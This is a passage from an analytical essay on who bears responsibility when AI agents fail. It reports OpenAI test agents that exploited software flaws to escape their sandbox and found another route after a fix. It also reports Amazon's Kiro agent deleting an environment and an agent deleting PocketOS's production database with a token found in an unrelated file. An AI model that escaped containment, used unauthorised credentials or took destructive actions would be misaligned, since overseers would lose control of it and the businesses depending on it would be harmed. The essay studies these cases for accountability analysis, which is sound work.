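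Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of who knew what.

### Security failure or safety culture?

Some of the evidence points to an ordinary security failure. The agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and OpenAI's network controls were too weak to contain the agents. In a letter of September 2, Representative Casar's office (2026) criticised "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". If that is the whole explanation, those in charge of OpenAI's research infrastructure and security should be held responsible, perhaps together with the software's supplier.

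The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this reading in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, arguing that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. OpenAI discusses its training failures at length, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. If alignment and safety culture failed, responsibility extends to the researchers who chose what to reward in training and to the senior leaders who decided how closely to monitor internal tests and how readily staff should stop them.

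The security explanation covers how the agents got out, but not why the work continued after three warnings. The repair of July 5 and 6 is the best evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Responders blocked the weakness they had found, but agents got out by another route within about a day of the restart. Closing one route was unlikely to be enough while the models kept searching for others, so somebody needed to ask why they were searching.

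A cultural failure is harder to show, because it depends on people's reasons. The culture failed if the on-call staff let the test run because they feared annoying the researchers, but if they had no rule for when to stop, the failure was procedural, and the managers who should have written the rule are more responsible than the staff on duty. OpenAI's remedies suggest that procedure was at least part of the problem. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which is the evidence needed to decide between the two explanations.

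There is some indirect evidence about culture. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, believes the two companies focus more on beating competitors than on safety. This is a serious criticism, but it does not concern these particular decisions.

Based on the public record, the restart of July 7 deserves more scrutiny than the advice of June 27. In June, on-call staff had seen hacking activity during a hacking test, but by July 7 OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a service outside their task. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, but finding out what the agents had been doing with the service was arguably part of their job.

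### Official inquiries

Members of Congress began asking questions within weeks. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its test environments. In August, Representative Casar's office requested the agents' logs and called for hearings and a full investigation that would cover possible negligence. OpenAI replied on August 31 without releasing the logs, and the September 2 letter called the reply insufficient.

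On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. He called it "reckless" not to take more drastic action once researchers knew what their agents were doing, according to Solender and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. He sent 16 questions, due by October 1, and requested documents on OpenAI's internal policies and procedures, which could help show whether on-call staff had a rule to follow. OpenAI's spokesperson told the press that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

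A September 9 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures and had made changes that left its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit. This could undermine OpenAI's remedies, because its new alerts depend largely on reading what a model writes as it reasons. If that reasoning becomes less informative, the staff who now have clearer authority to stop a run may not learn that they should stop it.

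OpenAI has also changed its position on regulation. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The existing law did not cover the breach, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued the company on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of making agents without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect users. Whatever the court decides, the case could reveal who approved the restart and what they had heard about the message board, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and its employees to testify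 under oath.

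## Whom do people blame when an agent fails?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may take years to establish who decided what. Colleagues, customers and journalists blame someone much sooner, often based on the first account they hear. Their judgements affect who loses a job, what a company fixes and, in cases decided by a jury, who pays.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people tend to blame the human nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

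One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from a tank and got it wrong. Managers had known for weeks about the faulty pipe involved and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

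Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Its speed sensors froze and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the aircraft's nose when they should have lowered it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Elish points out that if it does, a failure in the handover can only be the pilot's.

Approval gates for AI agents can have the same effect. Once an employee has clicked "approve", a bad payment looks like their mistake, however little time they had to check it. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine, and the nurse who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame.

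Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than its operators. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. A few selected cases can show that crumple zones form, but not how often.

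### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

Two months later, a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, described failures in the car. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, which left the safety driver as the only backup.

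The board's final report, in November 2019, still gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The driver had been looking at a phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the board also found that Uber had assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings of its drivers. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests and listed as a factor that the pedestrian had crossed away from a crosswalk.

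The consequences for Uber and the driver were uneven. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of the victim's family and sold its self-driving division in December 2020.

Elish's idea fits the outcome better than it fits the driver's conduct, because the driver had some control and could have looked up. But Uber had created a job that consisted of watching a machine and intervening at the last moment, which research on pilots had long shown people do badly. The driver deserved some blame, and so did the managers who had removed the second crew member and left the driver unsupervised, but only the driver went before a criminal court.

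### Amazon and the Kiro agent

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was disrupted for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The *Financial Times* first reported the disruption on 19 February 2026. According to TechTarget, the newspaper cited an anonymous source who said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

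Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said that no customer had contacted the company about it. The newspaper had also reported a second outage, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon and the newspaper may partly disagree about definitions, since Gizmodo reports that the other incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use.

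Both sides agree that somebody had too much access. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the disruption, whether a person or an agent was making the change. But permissions do not explain why the agent chose to delete the environment, when an engineer with the same access might well have chosen a less drastic repair.

It is also unclear who the "user" was. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. If so, the engineers were following an arrangement that somebody more senior had allowed. In its statement, Amazon does not say who misconfigured the access. Its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a change to the organisation's rules that would make little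 sense if the only problem were one careless engineer.

Amazon had a commercial reason to defend the agent, because it sells Kiro by subscription. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use among staff and tracked it closely. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. If that is right, the leaders who set the goal could also have foreseen the outages.

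The case partly fits the crumple-zone idea, because Amazon's explanation protected the technology by attributing the failure to a human. However, the engineers had much more control than the Uber driver, and Amazon did not name anyone or, as far as the public knows, punish anyone.

A similar dispute followed within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of later incidents. According to CNBC, the reference to AI was deleted from the document before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The deletion may have been an honest correction, but it shows how much an early account depends on who edits it.

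### Does an AI partner draw blame towards the human?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 online participants in total, that tested whether people lean towards blaming the human without being prompted to. Each participant read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was a person (in some versions, the participant), and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. Nothing in the story showed which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

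In the first experiment, people gave themselves 47.8 points when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. These averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.24). In the other three experiments, d ranged from 0.40 to 0.71. The effect appeared whether participants judged themselves or somebody else, and for both a filing error and falsified financial information.

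Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the one experiment that measured this perception, it accounted statistically for about 44% of the effect. Participants' beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

This finding is easy to overstate. In the first experiment, people still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. The slider also didn't let participants assign responsibility to the bank or the AI's supplier, so any they took off the AI had to go to the employee. The experiments were not preregistered, and all four used stories about bank loans.

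Restricting a human overseer's options may not shift responsibility to the people who imposed the restriction. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system left overseers with one, two, four or six possible interventions. The number of options did not affect how responsible participants held the AI or its developer.

### Adding the developer

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone involved. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Other versions changed who chose the method, swapped the human's and the AI's roles, or added the AI's developer. Between 50 and 82 people judged each version. The table shows average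 blame, rounded.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI asks for money, user chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hack, developer had released the AI knowing it could attack banks | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had skipped proper security tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

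In the last story, participants blamed the developer most, although it was furthest from the hacking. The developer received far more blame than the user (d = 1.55) and moderately more than the AI (d = 0.46). Participants also rated the developer highest for causal responsibility, at 82, followed by the AI at 73 and the user at 38.

People blamed the user less when the story included a negligent developer (36) than when it didn't (50), while their blame of the AI hardly changed. This comparison is across two separate studies, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Still, the story with the developer also mentioned that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse.

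Describing the AI in more detail had a similar effect. When the story divided it into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. As with the Shapley calculation for the refund loss, a party's share seems to depend partly on how many other contributors are listed.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

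An AI system cannot pay compensation, so when somebody must pay, any blame that people assign to it has to shift to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined where it goes in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each juror read two of four stories, including one in which an AI deletes business data, and divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. After being told that an AI cannot legally be at fault, the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

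Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 36% had assigned some fault to the AI at least once. That blame often moved to the victim or the user, a shift the researchers call "blame leakage". In the story they use as an example, an editor uses an AI system on an author's unpublished manuscript, and the manuscript then leaks.

| | Victim (author) | Deployer | User (editor) | AI |
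|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer absorbed the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror's second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |

The deployer's share of fault was 47% instead of 55%. Of the eight-point difference, two points went to the author and six to the editor. If the loss were $100,000 and the author's compensation were reduced in proportion to the author's share of fault, those two points would cost the author $2,000.

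By this measure, blame leaked in 73% of the 97 answers that had assigned fault to the AI. However, this juror's 12%, 47% and 41% are the shares you get by removing the AI and scaling up the other three in proportion. Another juror started from the same figures but then gave the author 25%, the deployer 30% and the editor 45%, so the deployer's share fell even though the AI's share had to be divided among the three. When the researchers counted only leakage beyond proportional scaling, they found it in 27% of the answers.

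The 73% figure is the relevant one for anyone who thinks a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. The 27% figure is better evidence that people are biased towards blaming users and victims, because proportional scaling can occur without bias.

### Why the results conflict

In one set of experiments, having an AI partner increased the blame on the human. In another, people blamed the AI more than its user, and in a third, most jurors assigned the AI no fault. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because two of the studies suggest that people judge a human more harshly than an AI in the same position. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who has an AI partner with a person who has a human one. Carro and Lagnado's role swap allows a similar comparison. Participants gave a human who chose to hack the accounts 94 points of blame and an AI that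 did the same 74.

The stories also differ in what the AI does. The bank's AI shares a task with an employee, and nobody knows which of them made the mistake. The hacking AI chooses a criminal method by itself. If perceived freedom to choose matters as much as both groups of researchers think, the tendency to blame the human may weaken as agents act more independently. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that it could even reverse when an AI has broad authority.

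Some people also reject the idea of blaming a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found in three earlier studies with 1,153 participants that how much people blamed an AI depended mainly on whether they considered it a suitable target. The mock jurors had also received training in legal fault before they answered, which may have discouraged them from blaming the AI.

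These findings don't support a simple version of the crumple zone, in which people automatically blame the nearest human. Participants who knew that the developer had skipped security tests blamed the developer most and the user least. But participants read such facts in a vignette, whereas after a real incident the facts may take months or years to emerge. In Tempe, the police chief spoke within days, while the safety board's final report took 20 months. In the Kiro case, the public has had to choose between the account of anonymous employees and a company statement. Crumple zones may therefore result more from who speaks first and what they leave out than from a bias in how people assign blame.

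The participants also had no jobs at risk, and someone who accepts 48 points of responsibility for an imaginary loan decision might behave very differently in front of a manager. Real jurors hear evidence from both sides and argue with one another before deciding. The experiments are good evidence of how people reason from agreed facts, but much weaker evidence of what happens inside a company after a failure.

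### Reviews that do not punish

The employee closest to a failure has good reason to keep quiet if they expect to be blamed. Many software companies therefore hold "blameless" reviews after an incident. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), an influential handbook, recommends assuming that people meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, then looking for the conditions that made the mistake likely. Amazon says it has used its Correction of Error process for more than two decades to review incidents, whether or not they affected customers. It does not say in its Kiro statement whether those reviews avoid blaming individuals.

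The first argument for this approach is that people report more of their mistakes. In 2001, Denmark passed a law protecting aviation staff who reported their own mistakes, and reports to its air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to hundreds. More reports do not prove that flying became safer, but an organisation has to know about a problem before it can fix it.

The second argument is that reviewers find more causes when they don't look for someone to blame. In the refund example, suppose a customer service employee had noticed the alerts at the fifth payment and assumed that somebody else was dealing with them. If the shop looks for a culprit, this employee will probably say nothing, and the shop may never learn that its staff thought the mailbox belonged to another team. OpenAI's on-call staff, whose reasons for letting the test continue in June 2026 remain unpublished,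 would probably also say nothing if the company looked for a culprit.

The main objection is that managers escape blame. If a review finds that "the process failed", the engineer who let an agent run unsupervised may avoid blame, but so does whoever decided that no second approval was necessary. Managers often commission the review, choose its scope and approve the final text. Employees may also reasonably resent a policy under which nobody is ever held responsible for conduct that everyone knew was dangerous.

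Supporters of "just culture", an approach that developed in aviation and healthcare, reply that a fair system still punishes recklessness. The safety consultant David Marx recommends support for people who make an honest slip, coaching for those who take a risk without recognising it or mistakenly believe it is justified, and a sanction for those who knowingly ignore a serious and unjustifiable risk. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason proposes asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent a repeat.

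The Kiro engineers would probably pass Reason's test, if it is true that AWS let them work without a second approval. The Uber driver is a harder case. Looking at a phone while responsible for a moving car seems reckless, but the company had given one person a monotonous job and seldom checked on its drivers. Reviewers in a just culture could sanction the driver, and would then have to apply the same standard to the managers by asking whether they knew that drivers were losing attention and carried on regardless.

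Whether anybody asks that question depends on who runs the review. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where an organisation draws it. If the shop's operations manager leads the inquiry into the refunds, the manager may conclude that the employee who ignored the alerts was careless and that the mailbox lacked an owner through bad luck. Somebody outside the manager's chain of command, with access to the manager's emails, is more likely to find out whether the manager knew that nobody was reading the alerts.

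## How do companies divide responsibility along the supply chain?

An investigator working for the shop can read the operations manager's emails, but not the vendor's test records or anything the model developer holds. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, study systems that several companies produce, deploy and use together, with data flowing between them. They call the limit on how far a company can see along its own supply chain the "accountability horizon".

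AI suppliers mostly sell access to a service that they continue to run, whereas in an ordinary supply chain, a factory that sells brake pads has no further control over them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes in *AI in your supply chain* that the data passes through many companies, while each company keeps control of its own system. This is why an agent builder may have to test its agent again when a supplier releases a new model version.

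### What each company can see and change

| Company | Can usually see | Can usually change | What it can plausibly say after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training, its tests and the text sent to the model | How readily the model stops and asks | It did not know what the tools were connected to |
| Agent builder | The harness and the record of a run | Instructions, blocked commands, approval gates | The customer supplied the access |
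| Tool or cloud provider | The request that reaches it and the credential used | What a credential permits, and whether an action is reversible | The request was valid |
| Deployer | Its own data, credentials and business | Access, spending limits, backups | The supplier advertised the product as safe |
| User | The task and what appears on the screen | The request, and sometimes the approval | Nobody explained the risk |

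Each of these replies can be true, because each company lacks something that another has. Even the agent's instructions may be split between companies. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), and that deployers and users will often be unaware of what others have added. Two instructions that are sensible separately may conflict without either writer knowing.

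*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business using an AI system may not know about risks that its suppliers created. A supplier may withhold what it knows, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from a combination of parts and appear only in use. The refund vendor's payment tool is an example of the third reason, since it was harmless as long as every confirmation arrived on time.

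Hu and colleagues point out that in an open market for agent add-ons, everyone benefits when a company tests the combinations, but that company pays the whole cost. Unless someone requires the tests, each company does best by leaving them to the others.

Buyers can't easily make up for this by reading what builders publish. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety tests of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Builders may have run tests without publishing them, but a deployer choosing an agent can judge only by what is published.

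### How modular work narrows responsibility

Engineers build large systems from modules, parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers from industry, academia and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often saw the questions in the guidelines as outside their power, ability or responsibility, and many thought such work belonged to the person before or after them in the supply chain.

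According to a summary of the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, modularity makes it harder to learn whether the data behind a component was biased, or how somebody will use the component later. Engineers who don't know these things find it harder to feel responsible, so the attitude in the study was not simply indifference. People can't build large systems without modularity, so telling engineers to care more won't remove it.

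Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists for assuming that an engineer can see and control the whole system. They would start from the engineer's actual position and relationships. For example, the vendor's engineer might tell the shop that the payment tool does not detect repeats, which the engineer can do without knowing anything about the shop's accounts.

Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and they took place before companies sold agents widely. But the pattern seems to hold between companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records let every participant plausibly blame another part of the chain.

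### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Anthropic had trained the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor, a coding product, supplied the harness. Railway, a cloud provider, stored the data, and PocketOS was both the deployer and the user.

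PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when a credential did not match. The agent searched for another and found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which took nine seconds to delete the storage volume holding the production database, the one customers were using.

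When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not it is the true one. Crane says the rules did exist, and that the reply matched Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project.

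| Party | Its own account | A safeguard it could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | None that Tom's Hardware had seen by late April | Training that made the model less likely to use a credential nobody had given it |
| Cursor, agent builder | None that Tom's Hardware had seen by late April | A block on destructive commands that works even if the model ignores its instructions |
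| Railway, cloud provider | The request carried a valid token, so the API carried it out as it always had | A delay before deletion, which its dashboard already had |
| PocketOS, deployer and user | It used a leading model with explicit safety rules, and did not know the token could delete data | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach, and a recent backup elsewhere |

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected all its customers. Railway replied in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post confirms that a deletion through the API took effect immediately, while deleting the same volume on the dashboard involved a 48-hour delay during which the user could cancel. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

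That difference is the hardest part of Railway's conduct to defend. The company had already decided that people clicking a button needed protection from their own mistakes, and programs make mistakes too. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on the API acting immediately, which is a reason to be careful about changing it, but Railway made the change within days. When Crane first posted publicly about the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", which is hard to reconcile with an API that worked as designed.

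The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him when he created one. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some tied to one project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Neither account establishes whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. A token confined to staging could not have deleted production data, but PocketOS needed a token to manage domains, and Abdelwahab does not describe an ordinary token limited to that job. A token tied to the production environment might have allowed the same deletion.

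Cursor's position is harder to assess without a statement from the company. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands that could "alter or destroy production environments". In its defence, Cursor could say that the agent used curl, a common program for sending requests over the internet. To detect the danger, the harness would have had to read the request and interpret what it would do on Railway. It could more easily have detected that the agent was using a credential from a file unrelated to its task.

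Crane says much less about PocketOS's own choices. The company's most recent recoverable backup was three months old, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Crane is right that copies stored with the original are poor protection, but a company whose customers can't operate without it should probably have found out earlier that its backups were stored this way. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) writes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been handed. "Handed" is too strong for a password left in an unrelated file, but Brinsa is right that restricting access limits damage more reliably than instructions do.

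### What PocketOS got back

Early reports described the loss as permanent, and the AI Incident Database's record of the case still includes a headline describing the backups as "zapped". When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect vehicles, and the rental businesses had no record of them.

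Railway then recovered the database, as Crane announced on 27 April. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says slightly more cautiously that the data was recovered "apparently in full". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, and Railway also keeps separate disaster-recovery copies at another site. He does not say which copy Railway used.

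The lasting harm was therefore the lost weekend and the reconstruction work, which changes whose safeguard mattered most. A delay before the deletion took effect would have prevented nearly all of this harm. A quicker answer from Railway might have done so too, since Railway could recover the data but took more than a day to establish that.

Some toolmakers now accept that it is their job to stop agents from deleting databases. Madden (2026), who works for the database software company Prisma, argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such losses "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." According to Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, its tool already refuses the most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. Prisma has a commercial interest in this argument because it is promoting a new version with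 stronger protection. Even so, suppliers rarely volunteer for a responsibility they could have left to their customers.

### How contracts move the cost

A contract may decide who pays for a loss, regardless of who could have prevented it. Suppliers write most of these contracts, and their terms tend to shift the cost towards the deployer.

**Usage terms** set out what the customer may do and must check. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms leave the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. This works for a draft letter, but when the output is a command that an agent runs within seconds, the customer can review it only if the harness pauses first.

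Suppliers can also enforce usage terms by withdrawing the service. On 29 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract under which Cursor offers OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the final day. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, which had bought Cursor's maker, would keep to its terms. About a million people pay for Cursor. Although nobody had accused them of breaking the terms, those who used OpenAI's models through Cursor would have to switch models or arrange their own access.

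**Liability caps** limit how much one party can claim from another. The 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited each side's liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. They also excluded most indirect losses, such as lost profits. Suppose the refund vendor had copied these terms and charged the shop £100 a month. The shop could then recover at most £1,200 of its £7,800 loss. If the vendor paid £10 a month for the model behind this agent, it could claim at most £120 from the model developer, even if the model was the main cause of the loss.

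There is a reasonable case for capping a supplier's liability. A company that sells a service for £10 a month can't insure every business that might connect it to a bank account, and without a cap the company would have to charge much more or refuse small customers. But the cap depends on the price of the service and is unrelated to the damage the supplier could have prevented.

**Indemnities** are promises to cover another party's costs if an outsider makes a claim. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. This is valuable to a publisher but would not help a company whose agent had deleted a database or overpaid a customer. The customer gives an indemnity in return, typically for claims caused by its own misuse of the service.

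**Insurance exclusions** can leave the deployer to bear the remaining losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover. These clauses would probably have made little difference to PocketOS, because standard general liability policies cover injury and damage to physical property, and usually do not count data as property. A company like PocketOS needs cyber or professional liability insurance. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that it can add to professional liability policies, covering any use of AI. A small vendor whose policy contains such an exclusion might be unable to pay a customer who won in court.

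Contracts bind only those who sign them. The rental businesses had contracts with PocketOS, but presumably none with Railway or Cursor, and the people waiting for their cars had no contract with any of the technology companies. Whether they could claim anyway depends on negligence law and statutory duties.

### The downstream principle

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a rule based on promise theory, a way of analysing cooperation between independent parts of a system. In promise theory, no agent (a term that includes people and ordinary software) can promise anything on another's behalf. A supplier can only offer an input, and the recipient decides whether to accept it. The proposed rule, called the downstream principle, is that whoever accepts an input is responsible for accepting it.

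Burgess applies this to an AI agent one exchange at a time. The model provider is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it. The agent's integrator is responsible for acting on the model's reply, even if the reply is inappropriate. A tool is responsible for allowing a request, and the agent is responsible for accepting the tool's result. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for using the chain.

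In the PocketOS case, Anthropic's model accepted a prompt and returned a reply. Cursor's harness accepted the reply and ran the command. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, so Railway was the downstream party at that point. PocketOS had accepted all three services. The principle therefore assigns responsibility within each exchange, but it provides no obvious way to weigh the exchanges against one another.

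Burgess's tie-breaker favours the suppliers, because terms and conditions transfer responsibility for safe use to the user and leave the provider responsible only for "serious bugs". On that view, most of the responsibility falls on PocketOS, unless immediate deletion through the API counts as a serious bug. Burgess also allows negligent policies to shift the blame, which could return some responsibility to Railway or Cursor.

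The principle is useful advice for deployers, because a recipient that depends on one supplier can also accept an offer from a second. PocketOS, for example, could have kept a daily backup with another company. As a rule for assigning responsibility, however, the principle assumes that the recipient knew what it was accepting. Burgess acknowledges that people often agree to terms with "only half a thought", and Crane says that nothing revealed what the token could do. If a recipient could not have discovered a risk, having accepted it is a poor reason for the recipient to bear the whole loss.

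### The best-placed party

The rival rule gives responsibility to whoever could best have prevented the harm. Lawyers and economists know a version of it as the "cheapest cost avoider", from the work of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a similar rule, which would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the system would remain the primary responsible party, but parties further up the supply chain would share responsibility.

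Under this rule, Railway appears most responsible for the immediate deletion, because it knew that the API lacked the delay, it alone could add one, and a single change protected every customer. PocketOS was best placed to keep a second backup, because only PocketOS knew how much a lost weekend would harm its customers. Cursor was best placed to stop the agent from using a stray credential. Anthropic could have made such behaviour rarer, but it knew the least about this volume.

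The rule has weaknesses too. A safeguard looks easy and obvious in hindsight, and delaying deletion is a problem for a customer who must erase confidential data at once. If Railway had to bear the whole loss, PocketOS would have less reason to pay for backups. The rule also requires someone to compare what each company knew and could have done, which means getting records from all of them.

In the PocketOS case, the best-placed-party rule gives the better result, provided that it allows more than one party to be held responsible. Under that rule, Railway is responsible for the missing delay and PocketOS for the old backup, whereas Burgess's tie-breaker would make PocketOS responsible for nearly everything. Neither rule settles who is responsible for the token. A recording of the screen where Crane created the token would show what PocketOS could have known, and whether Railway offered a safer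 option that would still have let PocketOS manage its domains.

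## Whom does the law hold responsible?

The car rental businesses in the PocketOS case would need a legal ground that does not depend on a contract to claim from Railway or Cursor. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court also has to find a person or company that is legally responsible for a promise, a careless act or a defective product.

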